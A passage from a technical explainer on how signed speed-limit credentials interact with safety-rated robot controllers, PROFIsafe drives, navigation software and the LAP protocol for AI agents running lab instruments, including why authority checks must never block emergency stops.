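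The rule protects against a signed limit that is too high, but it doesn't help if a lower limit never arrives. If the manager signs a limit of 0.2 m/s and the verifier crashes before passing it on, the controller still allows 0.5 m/s. Any limit that people's safety depends on therefore has to come from a safety-rated source, such as the stored site limit or the scanner. The risk assessment should assume that the credential's lower limit may not arrive.

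### A speed setting in navigation software

One developer has already used a derived permission to slow a robot during a job. The developer's forum post, *PlaceAuth/SPP v0.3.0* (2026), describes an experimental project in which a place sets requirements and a robot supplies evidence that it meets them. The software uses this evidence to choose the robot's operating profile. Version 0.3 adds signed Place Packages and a record of how the software reached each decision.

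The developer tested the project with Nav2, navigation software for ROS 2 robots. While Nav2 was following a path, a new profile cut the commanded speed from 1.0 to 0.5 m/s, and the goal stayed active. In another test, with the fleet software Open-RMF, a test robot could bid for a delivery when its profile was "admitted" but not when it was "denied".

The Nav2 result shows that a permission can affect a movement already in progress, which a check before the movement can't do. But the robot may not move at the speed the navigation software commands. It may roll faster down a ramp, or another program may send its own commands to the motors. Nav2's speed setting is also not a safety-rated limit. It has no assessed failure rate, and no independent channel stops the robot if the software fails to apply the setting.

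Robonix, a software wrapper for Nav2, adds a final check on the velocity command. It calculates the speed from the two horizontal components,

v = √(v_x² + v_y²)

and enforces a maximum independently of Nav2's controller. This could catch a mistake in that controller, but the check doesn't limit turning. If a robot turns on the spot at 1 radian per second, a corner 0.6 m from its centre moves at 0.6 m/s while the formula gives zero. For protecting people, a site would use such software to keep ordinary motion below the limit, with a safety-rated function behind it.

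### A safety drive that accepts a lower limit

Some safety-rated equipment can receive a new speed limit while a machine is running. Siemens' *Safety Integrated Function Manual* (2020) describes this feature for the S120, a drive that powers and monitors a motor. The limit arrives over PROFIsafe, a protocol for sending safety messages across industrial networks. The message contains a whole number N from 1 to 32,767, and the drive calculates

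limit = (N / 32,767) × L

where L is the limit that an engineer has stored in the drive. The largest N gives exactly L, so a message can lower the stored limit but can't raise it.

If the site limit L is 0.5 m/s, a credential for 0.3 m/s becomes N = 19,660, rounded down so that the result doesn't exceed 0.3 m/s. A credential for 0.8 m/s has no corresponding number, so the safety PLC would send 32,767 and the limit would stay at 0.5 m/s. If the drive receives an invalid value, it triggers a stop.

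A lower limit takes effect after a set delay, which gives the motor time to slow down. Slowing from 0.5 to 0.3 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 100 ms. With a delay of 150 ms, an axis that kept moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 7.5 cm before the drive triggered a stop. A higher limit takes effect immediately, so the safety PLC must verify that the increase is permitted before sending it.

The drive can also store three more limits, which a PLC can select instead of the adjustable one. An engineer has to keep all of them at or below the site limit. Otherwise, selecting a different limit would bypass the credential and could exceed the site limit.

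This method suits a conveyor or a straight axis better than a jointed arm, because each drive monitors only one motor. A shoulder joint turning at 0.625 radians per second moves the packing arm's gripper at 0.5 m/s when the gripper is 0.8 m from the joint's axis, but at only 0.25 m/s when it is 0.4 m away. A Universal Robots arm monitors the tool's speed directly, but without a restart it can only switch between the two sets of limits that engineers have stored.

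### How a safety fieldbus transfers settings

For a complete set of safety settings, PROFIsafe has an established procedure that checks whether a device holds the values an engineer approved. PI's *How to implement*, a guide from the organisation behind PROFIsafe, describes the main steps:

1. An engineer enters the settings in the device's own software tool and tests them.
2. The tool calculates a checksum of the settings.
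3. The engineer copies the checksum into the configuration of the safety PLC.
4. The device restarts, receives the checksum from the PLC and compares it with its stored settings.

The settings may take up a few bytes for a simple module or tens of kilobytes for a laser scanner. The device rejects new settings if the checksum doesn't match, according to an ABB manual.

A checksum can't show that the engineer entered the right numbers, so WAGO's *Offline Parameterization with the Safe PLC Engineering Tool* adds a manual comparison. The software displays the settings again, and a person compares them line by line with the intended values before the software calculates the checksums. *F_iPar_CRC*, from the drive manufacturer SEW-Eurodrive, also has engineers archive an acceptance report that contains the approved value.

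The procedure also helps when a device breaks. A replacement usually lacks the approved settings, so its checksum differs from the one in the PLC. The replacement then requests the stored settings from a server, so nobody has to enter them again.

A site could connect this procedure to a credential by having the manager sign a SHA-256 hash of the approved settings file. The verifier would refuse new jobs if the controller's settings had a different hash. The signature would also show which key was used to approve the settings. The safety controller would still enforce its limits even if the verifier failed.

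### Units and coordinate frames

Software between the credential and the controller has to convert units, and the lowest-limit rule can hide a mistake in that conversion. Suppose the machine cap is 1.0 m/s, the site limit is 0.5 m/s, and a credential limits the arm to 300 mm/s, but the software reads the credential's limit as 300 m/s. The controller calculates min(1.0, 0.5, 300) and allows 0.5 m/s. The arm stays within the site limit but can exceed the credential's limit, and no error message appears. The software should therefore report any value far above the machine cap.

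Percentages can cause the opposite problem. Robonix has a command that sets speed as a percentage of the maximum. If the maximum is 1.0 m/s and a program sends 0.5, meaning 0.5 m/s, the robot slows to 0.5% of the maximum, or 5 mm/s.

A speed limit of zero also needs a clear meaning. A manager might sign a limit of 0 m/s to keep the arm still, but Schneider Electric's module ignores a limit of zero, and Siemens' drive can't represent one because its range starts at 1. A stop should therefore have its own command.

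A credential also has to state what the speed refers to. If an arm on a mobile base moves its gripper forwards at 0.3 m/s relative to the base while the base drives forwards at 0.3 m/s, the gripper approaches a person at 0.6 m/s. Each controller could still report that its own part was within a 0.3 m/s limit.

Zones need a coordinate frame, which defines where the axes start and which way they point. VDA ties each set of zones to a named map but leaves out the map's version so that one set can work with several versions. If a new version shifts the origin by 5 cm, every zone shifts by 5 cm relative to the floor. For the packing arm, an error of 1° in the recorded direction of its base would shift a boundary 0.8 m from the base by about 14 mm. A signed zone should therefore identify the map version and the calibration that connects the map to the arm.

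VDA also requires a robot to slow to a speed zone's limit before any part of the robot or its load enters. A credential for an arm also needs to specify which parts trigger the limit, because a long box can enter a zone before the gripper holding it does.

### LAP divides safety between three places

Laboratory instruments raise similar questions about which software should check what. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, propose the Lab Agent Protocol, through which AI agents would operate laboratory equipment. They divide safety into three parts:

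- **Instrument:** The software that controls an instrument must reject or abort any task outside the instrument's physical limits. The manufacturer decides how to enforce them.
- **Operation:** A person must approve hazardous operations. The protocol defines how the instrument's software checks that approval.
- **Workflow:** A coordinator looks for steps that are safe alone but dangerous together, such as making an air-sensitive sample and then measuring it in the open air.

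At the packing station, the safety-rated controller would handle the first part and the credential would handle the second. The third would need software that oversees several machines, because neither the arm nor the credential verifier has information about what happens to a box at the next station.

LAP sorts operations into four classes. S0 covers emergency commands, which are always permitted, and S1 covers routine work. S2 covers costly or hard-to-reverse operations. S3 covers hazards such as lasers, high voltage and robots working near people. An S3 operation needs a token signed by a human safety authority and confirmation that the instrument's interlocks, which prevent it from running in an unsafe state, are in order.

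The token is valid for one exact request. Software converts the parameters to standard units, sorts them by name and combines them with the identifiers of the instrument and the operation. It then calculates a SHA-256 hash:

h = SHA-256(instrument, operation, parameters)

An approval for 0.3 m/s still works if the request gives the speed as 300 mm/s, because both become the same value before hashing. A request for 0.5 m/s produces a different hash, so the instrument's software rejects it. Each approval works only once, so an agent can't reuse it to repeat a task.

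This precision can conflict with the lowest-limit rule. If the approved speed is exactly 0.5 m/s and someone comes near, the controller has to slow the arm below the approved value. Defining the parameter as a maximum speed avoids the conflict, because the arm can then slow down and stay within the approval.

Frequent approvals are also a problem, because people would soon approve requests without reading them. If each pick were a separate S3 task, a packing-station arm that picks up 200 boxes in ten minutes would need a token every three seconds. Zhu and colleagues want S3 operations to be rare and recommend standing permissions for frequent S2 work. The whole ten-minute mission could be one task, but a single approval would then cover all 200 picks.

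Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the token can't stop a careless person from signing or compromised instrument software from ignoring it. A laboratory might also label a hazardous operation as routine. Physical interlocks therefore remain the last line of defence. LAP is an unimplemented design and isn't meant for real-time motor control.

### Why an authority check must not block a stop

Morrison's draft for industrial control systems requires verifiers to refuse commands they can't check, but no authority check may delay or prevent a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown or a hardware interlock. These functions must still work when every network and permission service is unreachable.

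The authority check belongs in the path of new commands, while the stop button and scanner connect directly to the safety-rated controller. If the verifier refuses a new pick, the arm stays where it is and the station loses some time, but if it blocked an emergency stop, the arm would keep moving at 0.5 m/s towards whatever made someone press the button. Helixar Labs similarly limits HDP-P to authorisation and excludes low-level safety systems.

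When an arm receives a continuous stream of commands, even a command to slow from 0.5 to 0.2 m/s counts as new. A verifier that has lost its connection might therefore refuse it and leave the arm at the higher speed. Software can avoid this by accepting speed reductions without a credential, much as trains accept emergency stop messages without an authentication code.

RCAN, a robot communication protocol, rejects a command if the AI model's reported confidence is below a set threshold. The sample configuration in its *Physical AI Safety* documentation gives the emergency stop a threshold of 0.50, so RCAN would reject a stop that the model proposed with a confidence of 0.40. The threshold is lower than for other commands, but uncertainty is often a good reason to stop. A site using this configuration would need a separate stop that doesn't pass through RCAN.

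LAP's emergency stop bypasses both the instrument's reservation and the scope of the sender's credential, so an agent with permission for only one operation can still stop the instrument. But the sender must have current or recent access and authenticate over the network, so this stop can't replace a wired button.

### Confirming that a limit is in force

After sending a lower limit, the verifier must be able to detect when that limit takes effect. One of Siemens's PROFIsafe message formats has a field for the requested limit and another in which the drive returns the active limit. The site's software can hold back a new job until the active limit is no higher than the requested one.

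A confirmation sent on receipt would come too early, because the old limit stays active until the new one takes effect. Rounding can also make the displayed limit differ slightly from the requested one, so any comparison of the two needs a small tolerance.

The motion-planning software also needs the new limit. Otherwise, the learned policy may keep commanding 0.5 m/s and trigger a stop each time the arm exceeds 0.3 m/s. Siemens' drive can output a lower ceiling for the commanded speed, set as a percentage of the active limit. At 80%, a limit of 0.3 m/s gives a ceiling of 0.24 m/s. A runtime shield could use this ceiling to keep the arm working below the safety limit.

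### When permission expires during a movement

Suppose the packing arm's credential expires two seconds into a three-second lift. VDA's recommendation has three options for a similar case, in which a mobile robot loses permission for a zone it has already entered:

- **Stop** where it is and report an error. This is the default.
- **Continue** along its path.
- **Evacuate** the zone.

The right choice depends on the place. Stopping suits an empty aisle, but a robot that stops in front of a fire door may create a hazard. For the packing arm, the best choice may be to put the box down and wait.

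A credential's expiry must not raise the arm's speed limit. If the credential limits the arm to 0.3 m/s and the site limit is 0.5 m/s, removing the expired credential from the calculation raises the limit to 0.5 m/s, and the arm could then speed up. The software should keep the old limit until the arm has stopped or a new credential has arrived.

The verifier can prevent many of these cases by checking how long the credential will remain valid before it lets a movement start. A three-second lift with a two-second margin would need a credential valid for at least five more seconds. This check doesn't help when the manager withdraws the credential unexpectedly.

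VDA also requires the fleet control system to treat a withdrawn permission as active until the robot acknowledges the withdrawal. The system therefore shouldn't send a second robot into the zone before the first has acknowledged. This wait is needed because the protocol sends these messages on a best-effort basis, and some may not arrive. A permission can also include an expiry time, so it ends even if the withdrawal is lost.

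### When the connection fails

The right response to a lost connection depends on what the connection carries. VDA recommends that a mobile robot that loses contact with the message server finish the part of its route that the fleet control system has already released and go no further. This avoids unnecessary stops where radio reception is poor. VDA states that its document is not a safety standard, so the robot's own safety functions have to protect people while it is still moving.

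A safety fieldbus allows much less time. Each PROFIsafe device has a watchdog, a timer that checks whether the next valid message arrives on time. SEW-Eurodrive's *Entering safety parameters* recommends setting it to at least three times the cycle time of the safety program. Typical values are 150 ms or more. At 0.5 m/s, the arm travels 7.5 cm in 150 ms, and the engineer has to add the distance it needs to stop.

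At the packing station, if the verifier loses contact with the credential's issuer, the arm could finish its current lift under the existing limits and accept no new jobs. If the safety PLC loses contact with a drive, the drive should stop the motor without waiting for the lift to end.

### Who may raise a limit

Lowering a limit mainly causes delay, so many parts of the system can be allowed to do it. Raising one needs more care, and the robot's own software is a poor judge of when doing so is safe. *AgentEnvelope* (McPhillips, 2026), an Internet-Draft and work in progress, describes a robot with a signed order to collect a trolley from bay 7, but someone has since moved the trolley to bay 4. The signature is still valid, but the order no longer fits the situation.

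In McPhillips's design, the robot may report the mismatch but should not decide whether its own permission remains in force. A separate evaluator makes that decision using evidence from sufficiently independent sources. For the packing arm, this would let the planning software request a lower speed at any time. Restoring 0.5 m/s would require the safety-rated scanner to detect that the area was clear, because the software's report that the person had left might come from the same faulty camera image as its plan.

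In Morrison's draft, the approval a command needs depends on its possible physical consequences. A change within a range that interlocks already protect can rely on a standing permission, although the draft recommends a human decision. A change that affects safety or reliability, such as one that leaves this range, requires a record that a person approved that specific action. For example, raising the credential limit from 0.2 to 0.4 m/s could rely on a standing permission, because the controller still enforces the site limit of 0.5 m/s. Raising the site limit to 0.8 m/s would require a record of a person's approval.

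That second change requires more than a signature. In the earlier collision model, raising the speed from 0.5 to 0.8 m/s increases the force on a freely moving hand from 103 to about 165 N. The arm also needs more room to stop, so the scanner may have to detect people from farther away. A safety engineer has to reassess these effects, change the stored settings and test the arm before anyone can use the higher limit.
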